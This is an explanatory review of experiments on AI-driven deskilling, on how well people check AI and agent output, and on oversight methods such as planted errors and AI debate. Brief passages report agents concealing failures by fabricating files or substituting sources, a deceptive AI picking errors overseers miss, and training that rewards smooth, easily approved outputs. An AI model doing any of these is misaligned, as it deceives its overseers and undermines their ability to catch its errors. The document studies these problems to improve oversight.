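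- Karny and colleagues (2024), according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), found that AI helped while people had it and detected neither a loss of skill nor a gain afterwards.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* reports that medical students who studied with AI did better than those who studied traditionally, by 1.39 standard deviations after a week and 1.01 after a month. These gains are too large to take at face value. Structured tutoring by people raises scores by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, according to a review that Contractor and Reyes cite. The medical study suggests that novelty may explain part of the advantage.

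Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and then tested them without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29, so the well-known harmful results are not typical of the field. But many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors, so they are weak evidence about the ordinary chatbots that most people use. Small studies with unremarkable results may also go unpublished. Fan cites a review of AI in mathematics education that found substantial publication bias, and another in which only 21 per cent of 56 studies had enough participants to meet a minimum standard.

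### The help a study assigns and the use people choose

In nearly every trial, people who asked for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked for answers. Because of what the researchers randomised, this is weaker evidence than it seems that AI is harmless if people use it properly.

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who got an assistant. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, so if they later differ by more than luck would produce, access to the assistant caused the difference. But the engineers chose for themselves whether to ask about concepts or ask for code. Asking about concepts may have taught them more, or curious engineers may tend to ask about concepts and would have done well on the quiz anyway.

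Comparing people by how they chose to use an AI can be misleading, because they may have differed beforehand. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent of the people with the assistant said they used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. Those who used it for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the group without AI, at 77 per cent. These results fit the hopeful view, but the 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89 per cent. Their score can hardly be due to the assistant, so they were presumably better at fractions or more determined, even though an easy test at the start had found no significant differences. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the rest in skill or determination.

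Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern in student essays. Students who had the AI do the work wrote essays that graders rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote without AI, they scored slightly below that comparison group. But only six or seven students used AI in this way, and they had chosen to do so.

Researchers can test the hopeful view properly by randomly assigning different kinds of help. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this with the same AI tool. Four of them raised later test scores by steering learners towards doing more of the thinking:

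- Bastani and colleagues' tutor raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the plain chatbot.
- A requirement to take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14.
- Written guidance raised them by 0.22 in one experiment.
- A structured sequence of prompts raised them by 0.78.

In the other two, students learned no more from a tutor designed to support learning than from ordinary ChatGPT, and written guidance from Franco and colleagues stopped many students from pasting in questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Students who pasted heavily had scored below those without AI. If pasting had caused all of that deficit, reducing it should have raised scores.

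On balance, these experiments support designing AI to leave some of the thinking to the user, though the benefit is usually modest. But withholding too much can also fail. Fan cites a semester-long trial of 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues, in which students who got direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got questions that only prompted reflection. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

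The best use of AI may also depend on what people do without it. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt questions with an AI before they were taught the material. For the next seven weeks, some students practised recalling the material at intervals and others studied with AI however they liked. Those who practised recall did better on the final test. Because students were assigned to the two methods at random, this is evidence that scheduled recall works better than letting students direct their own study with AI.

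Fan emphasises that even random assignment can establish only the effect of a tutor that gives hints, not the effect of thinking harder, because one pupil can click through hints without thinking and another can study a complete answer closely. Random assignment also measures an average over the different ways people choose to use the AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 61 per cent of AI users only worked with the AI and never had it do the work for them. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, coincidentally also 61 per cent of the AI group mainly took answers. This difference in use may be a large part of why one trial found a gain and the other a loss. A laboratory that wants to predict its own result would need to know which group its staff resemble.

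Rules against using AI may not help much if nobody enforces them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter warnings.

### Short trials, mostly of beginners

The trials are too short to detect the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Most lasted between 15 minutes and a few hours, and even the longest followed people for weeks or months.

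Two longer studies suggest harm, but neither is conclusive. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. People's accuracy before receiving AI help did not detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new questions just after using AI fell over the weeks. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve, appeared to do better on them when unsupervised, and did worse under supervision, as one would expect if they were copying answers. However, this study wasn't a trial, and other things also changed in schools over those years.

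Nearly all of the trials tested people who were learning something new, so they are evidence about never-skilling more than deskilling. This includes the engineers, who were beginners only with Trio. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The fractions experiments come closer to testing an old skill, but adults who do badly on three problems right after losing an assistant have not necessarily lost the ability to do fractions. Most of the evidence on experts who stop practising comes from records of working doctors and competitive programmers, not from trials.

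The AI systems in these trials are also old. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023, when it got half of the school's problems wrong. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, as did Contractor and Reyes. Greater accuracy alone probably won't remove the harm, because Liu and colleagues' assistant already had the right answers and people still did worse afterwards. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, though it compared only early ones. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, but they didn't test this. They think the effort of working out what to ask a chatbot may itself teach people something, and an agent that takes on the whole task requires much less of that effort.

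Some of the skills in these tests may matter less in the future. Few scientists need to add fractions by hand, and an engineer may never need to know Trio if an AI writes all the code that uses it. Liu and colleagues reply that fractions are a foundation for algebra, so a child who skips them can't learn the mathematics that does matter. That is a good argument about schools, but it is weaker for adults who already know algebra. Shen and Tamkin partly avoided the problem by leaving code-writing out of their quiz and testing skills a supervisor would need, such as finding errors. But none of these trials tested whether people who had used AI became worse at choosing a research question, or at noticing that an analysis had left out an option they cared about.

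## Experiments on how well people check AI work

People who direct an AI can usually still use it when they check its work, so how well they work without it is only part of what matters. They also have to notice when the AI is wrong, often in work they didn't do themselves.

### Following a confident wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how well people check AI answers, using seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short, confident explanation either way.

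The first of three experiments had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than people without it (77 against 65 on a scale of 0 to 100), though about half of its answers were wrong.

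Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for cases in which the person keeps reasoning about the rest of the problem. But they counted everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some of these people quite likely thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake. The 14-point fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 80 per cent.

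On average, the chatbot helped a little. If half of its answers were wrong, people who had it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, against 46 per cent for those without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. But it is a poor policy for an overseer, whose job is to catch wrong answers.

In the third experiment, participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they were rewarded for correct answers and told immediately whether they were right. Those who got this feedback, plus 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants. Even so, they solved only about 46 per cent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, while 64 per cent of them solved a puzzle they had to do without it. Working scientists may wait months for such feedback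 on an analysis, or never get it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites earlier experiments that found similar problems among professionals. Jussupow and colleagues (2021) found that incorrect AI advice led doctors to make more wrong diagnoses than no advice did. Both novices and experienced radiologists made these errors, often because they didn't monitor their own reasoning or the system well. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

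Fügener and colleagues (2021) found that AI advice made individuals more accurate, but groups that used AI were far less effective than groups that didn't. With the advice, people gave more similar answers and lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked. For example, if three people are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 78 per cent of the time. If all three copy an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, each of them improves, but their vote is now right only 75 per cent of the time.

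### Checking an agent's code

Short puzzles are very different from the work of an AI agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to that work. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, along with an agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning an error that the tests did not detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

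Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In most cases where participants failed to fix a defect, they had checked the code, but in the wrong way. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Participants relied on the compulsory tests alone in only 6 of the 71 cases. In another 23, their extra checks were generic, and in 5 they looked for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but they missed its meaning in 5 of these and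 failed to fix the code in 4 others. In the remaining 2 cases, they fixed the defect by reading and editing the code directly.

Knowing what to look for seems to have come from programming skill. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's concern about losing practice. It also makes the weak debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial more worrying.

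A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly failing task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive, because only six people had a correct task in between. The overall success rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.

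Showing people more of what an agent did may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants used it for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. People found the agent's log hard to review because it was so long and repetitive. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not clearly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement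 in accuracy.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of AI-written code is a dead end, because AI writes code faster than people can read it and people are badly placed to find its errors. AI reviewers have become good at finding them. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Grok 4.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found 74 to 78 per cent of the security flaws in 265 code changes.

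People still find bugs that AI misses. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the best AI reviewer caught 71.9 per cent of a set of bugs, people caught 50 per cent, and the two together caught 82.1 per cent. The AI therefore missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had found. The 50 per cent doesn't measure human ability, because the researchers built the set so that human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the code was accepted.

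Code review also spreads knowledge of the code among staff. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that over 95 per cent of AI comments dealt with defects or code improvements. Human reviewers gave a broader range of feedback, including comments aimed at understanding the code and sharing knowledge. A company that leaves review to AI could end up with working code that none of its staff can explain.

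### Fewer errors despite weaker checking

Worse checking doesn't have to mean more errors in the finished work, because a better AI makes fewer errors in the first place. If an AI produces N outputs, a share e of them contain an error, and a person catches a share c of those errors, then the number that get through is:

N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 100 outputs and the person checking them catches 70 per cent of the errors. Then 3 errors get through. If a better AI makes only 2 errors and the person, now checking less carefully, catches 20 per cent of them, an average of 1.6 get through. The finished work has fewer errors even though the checking is much worse. But the checking now makes little difference, since only 2 errors would get through without it.

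If the AI's error rate were below about 5 per cent, someone who caught 39 per cent of errors, as in the coding experiment, would miss errors in fewer than 3 in 100 outputs. For routine work, this is a good reason not to worry too much about careless checkers.

This depends on knowing the AI's error rate, which is hard to measure when the people checking miss many errors. If 2 in every 100 outputs contain an error, a person who catches 20 per cent of the errors will find an average of 0.4 per 100 outputs, and may conclude that the AI is wrong only 0.4 per cent of the time.

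The formula also counts all errors equally, although a single wrong drug dose can do more harm than hundreds of mislabelled graphs. In the example, the second arrangement is worse if its average error does more than 1.9 times as much harm as the average error in the first. That could easily happen if better AI mostly stops making small mistakes but still occasionally makes a severe one.

Errors that several systems share are harder to catch. Suppose a second AI catches 75 per cent of the first one's errors, about the rate in the security test. An error rate of 2 per cent then falls to 0.5 per cent. If both systems have the same blind spots, the rate stays at 2 per cent. Repeating the work in other laboratories won't help if they all use the same model, because their results may agree and still be wrong.

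Deliberate deception is worse than honest mistakes, because a deceptive AI could choose the errors people are least likely to notice. The share of honest mistakes that people catch is therefore a poor guide to how much deception they would catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files or replacing sources they could not open.

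### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's chemical plants did not have. Developers often use people's approval to train AI systems or judge their success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which lead users to check even less.

They propose six kinds of remedy:

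- Friction: people record their own view before they see the AI's, or say what evidence would change their mind before they approve a risky step.
- Fewer decisions: the agent works freely within set limits and asks for approval only where it needs human judgment.
- Monitoring: managers watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and plant known errors to see whether people catch them.
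- Training: people regularly do the work without AI, and learn what kinds of error to expect from it.
- Scheduling: overseers take breaks, share long tasks and rotate between jobs.
- Roles: overseers have the right expertise, get credit for careful checking and do not benefit from approving the work.

Mitchell and colleagues drew these remedies from earlier research but did not test them, and call for others to do so. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for friction, citing experiments in which people over-relied on AI less often if they had to make an initial decision before seeing its advice. Those experiments dealt with AI advice rather than agents that work for hours. Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports rewarding accuracy, although it combined payment with immediate feedback, so we can't tell which helped.

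Planting errors may be the most useful proposal, because it measures how many errors people catch. If a person finds 10 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 20 per cent. If they also find 4 real errors in 1,000 outputs, there are probably about 20 real errors in total. This estimate works only if the real errors are about as easy to find as the planted ones, which would not be true if the AI were deceptive. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could misuse such monitoring as workplace surveillance.

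There is still little evidence that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised it. In the coding experiment, participants got better at checking. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. But the experiment was short and few jobs give such prompt feedback, so people could still get worse over several years of approving an agent's work.

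Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a long plan is still running. This difference is real, but it matters mainly to someone who supervises an agent live.

### Using AI to help people judge

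AI can also help people judge work that is beyond their ability. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who doesn't know the answer decides which is right. Researchers hope each system will expose the other's errors.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on whether reading an AI debate helps them pick the correct one of two statements. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges picked the correct statement 41 per cent of the time before they read a debate and 58 per cent afterwards. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be the wrong one, and accuracy hardly changed (51 per cent before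 and 49 per cent after).

Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 58 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each of the five conditions also had only about 100 people, so the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and for a single adviser could be chance. Groups of judges did better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent.

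Results were less consistent with AI judges. Without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but did not clearly help the other models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests a reason. Debate helped AI judges only when the AI critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges then ended up about as accurate as the critic. Those judges may have deferred to the critic rather than weighed its arguments. If human judges did the same, debate would give better answers without giving people an independent check.

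Another approach is to have people check only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3 per cent of the time, against 60.5 per cent for the AI. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. It reached 91.3 per cent when people also saw the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

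This is some of the best evidence that people can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. But these figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, which people did not check under this arrangement. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5 per cent. The evidence given to people also stopped helping them as they got better with practice, and forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

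*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that seeing an AI's answers helps people mostly when the AI is right. On questions where the AI had low confidence, one form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but produced no clear gain when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

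In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, another Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) offer broader criteria for deciding how closely to supervise AI. Tasks with easily verified results, such as mathematical proofs, need little trust in the AI. Open-ended research needs either a highly trusted AI or expensive human checking. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, need stricter limits than drafting an email. These criteria fit the checking arithmetic well because they direct human attention to errors that are harmful and hard to detect.

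Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to verify them, instead of carrying out any request their safety rules allow. This could save people from approving every step, but an agent can ask for help only when it recognises that it needs to. The AI fact-checker's confident errors show this won't always happen. Tomašev and colleagues also say it is crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes, but they don't give a number.

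### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor a system for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene or override the system.

These requirements do not apply yet. Many of the Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III, which include Article 14. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product laws. Most laboratory research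 falls outside the listed areas.

The experiments suggest that letting people override an AI is much easier than getting them to do it at the right time. Everyone in Shaw and Nave's experiments was free to reject the chatbot's answer, but they usually didn't when it was wrong. Warnings about automation bias are probably not enough, because participants in the coding experiment knew that the tests could miss errors and still failed to fix most of the silent defects.

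Employers could help overseers catch more errors by choosing people who know the work, giving them prompt feedback, and showing them the evidence before the AI's verdict. None of these experiments tested trained overseers in the jobs the law covers, and some participants in the coding study put in less effort because the stakes were low. Real overseers might therefore do better. Regulators could find out by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many its overseers catch.

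## Measurements of skill in working professionals and competitors

Most experiments on AI and skill last hours or weeks, but professionals may work with AI for years. A few studies have measured how well these professionals perform without it. The best-known study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the same video and mark anything that looks like a growth.

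### Colonoscopies without the AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without it afterwards. The data are consistent with a true fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

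These doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. The study counted only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during AI-assisted colonoscopies. If they are right, the doctors lost attention rather than skill, but a missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient.

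The fall might also have little to do with AI, because the patients and the workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study didn't record how long they spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over, compared with 15 per cent of younger ones. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37 per cent.

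The AI-assisted results give another reason to suspect that the patients differed between the two periods. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Pooled trials suggest that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points. The AI may have helped much less than usual in these centres, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that exposure to AI lowers unaided performance in the trials too, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

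The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women, who account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, a drop that could be chance. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also fell the most, as they would if their autumn rates had been high by chance. But chance at those two centres doesn't explain why the rate fell at all four.

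Budzyń and Romańczyk said in comments carried by The Hospitalist that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". A few months later, in their reply to letters about the study, they were more cautious and called it hypothesis-generating. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who get reliable help with spotting growths may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter, which they call "skill reallocation". This is plausible, but the study didn't measure those other tasks, so nobody knows whether the doctors got better at them. Van de Sande and colleagues also advise hospitals to schedule regular work with the AI off and to record performance with and without it separately, which is sound advice either way.

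### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found adenomas of any size in the Polish study and growths of at least 5 mm in the Norwegian one, so only figures in the same row can be fairly compared.

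| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 colonoscopies with AI, far more than the Polish doctors. After adjustment, their odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times their odds before AI, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, below that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway. The inexperienced doctors found more growths with the AI but kept no clear benefit once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes the group's result less certain.

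Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. When their unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the Norwegian study excluded the smallest growths. Perhaps doctors who get used to AI miss mainly small growths, which are less dangerous.

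The idea of a temporary loss fits less well with a three-year study at one Japanese centre. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, equipped half the examination rooms with AI and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. The unaided detection rate did not decline while AI was in use in the other rooms. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the centre introduced AI improved in their unaided work, while the others did not change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors can also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a small loss.

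The three studies provide little evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose the ability to find growths. They provide stronger evidence that hospitals should check how well doctors detect growths without AI. In the second period, the Polish centres' overall detection rate, combining work with and without AI, was about 24 per cent. That rate would have shown a fall but understated the drop in unaided work.

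### What pilots forget

Aviation has a much longer record of people supervising machines that do work they once did themselves. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

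This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skill to fade without use. According to NASA slides on the research, people keep hand-eye skills they once learned well but need regular practice to recall procedures and reason through steps. But in their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

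If Casner and colleagues are right, aviation is a worrying precedent for research, because directing and checking an AI's analysis depends almost entirely on the kind of skill that faded in pilots. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to have more trouble with thinking tasks, as AIN (2014), an aviation news service, also reported. This suggests a remedy, since a pilot who follows what the autopilot is doing and works out what it should do next may get much of the practice that flying by hand would provide. But the evidence is a correlation among 16 pilots, and those whose skills were already weaker may have found it harder to stay engaged.

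Airlines and regulators have responded mainly by requiring or encouraging practice. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A rule it adopted later that year requires airline pilots to practise slow flight, instrument departures and arrivals, and the loss of reliable airspeed readings by hand in simulators. Both came before Casner and colleagues published their results and emphasise handling the aircraft more than the reasoning skills that faded in that study. According to Inside Science, Casner's team recommended practising those reasoning skills too, in flight or in simulators, and teaching pilots to monitor the automation actively.

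Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to deskilling in the strict sense than the Polish result, since the accountants had gone without practice for years rather than months.

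### People who kept their gains

Some people become better at working without AI after using it. In a call centre studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), an AI assistant made staff more productive, with the largest gains among novices and less skilled workers. Yao recounts that when the assistant broke down, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

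Outages are useful evidence because staff don't choose when they happen. The most likely explanation for the gain in speed is that staff had read good answers so often that they remembered them. But some of the gain may have come from ordinary experience, since staff had also been in the job longer by then. Speed is also weak evidence of whether they could handle a problem the assistant had never shown them.

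*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, reports less favourable results for a similar tool. The AI suggested diagnoses and solutions that customer service staff could use, change or ignore. Customer ratings rose most for staff who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. The experiment measured performance with the AI present and left deskilling to later research, so it can't show whether the highest-rated staff lost skill or were merely distracted by the suggestions.

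Chess provides stronger evidence that training with a machine can build human skill. Chess computers spread in Western countries from the late 1970s but became widely available to Soviet players only after the fall of the Iron Curtain, so researchers could compare players who got them at different times. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. According to Yao, training with computers raised ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players, while players at world-champion level didn't gain.

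Eleven points is small, but it could add up. In the chess rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player who leads a previously equal opponent by 11 points has an expected score of 0.516 instead of 0.5. If the gain continued for ten years, the lead would be 110 points and the expected score 0.65.

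Chess computers helped because they replaced the opponent and left the player to do the thinking. Players who lived far from a strong club could practise against a strong opponent every evening, though they did not learn to exploit human mistakes, because computers don't make them. Tournaments also banned computers, so players had good reason to build their own skill. That reason largely disappears where the rules allow computers during play. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments and in ones that allowed chess engines, and found that AI made their traditional chess abilities obsolete. A laboratory where scientists always have AI is more like a tournament that allows engines.

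### Programmers and AI-free contests

Competitive programmers can use AI to help them practise or instead of practising. From 2018 to 2025, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where anyone can practise programming problems and enter rated contests. Nobody supervises the practice, and the site can't enforce its 2024 ban on AI in contests. Yao matched some users to lists of finalists at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school pupils. Both competitions have qualifying rounds and supervised finals without AI.

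Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in how people practised. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution tends to solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three measures into one score. Skilled programmers might show the same pattern, but before AI was available, higher-rated users did not show it more than lower-rated users.

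Among the 5,283 active users who were not on the finalists' lists, those with more AI-like practice improved more slowly. The average rating gain was 300 points, and users who scored one standard deviation higher on AI-like practice gained about 18 points less. For users who joined after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out in 2021, the difference was about 34 points. Among the 1,407 users on the lists, it was about 4 points, which could easily be chance.

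Yao studied 67 ICPC finalists who had started competing since Copilot's release. Those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, on an average of 4.8. This association narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the scores were for teams of three, not individuals.

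Yao explains the difference with a simple model. Skill comes only from effort, and AI increases what a person learns from that effort but teaches nothing to someone who makes none. If a place in the finals is worth V, practice gives a probability P of winning one, and the effort costs κ, then practising is worthwhile when:

V × P > κ

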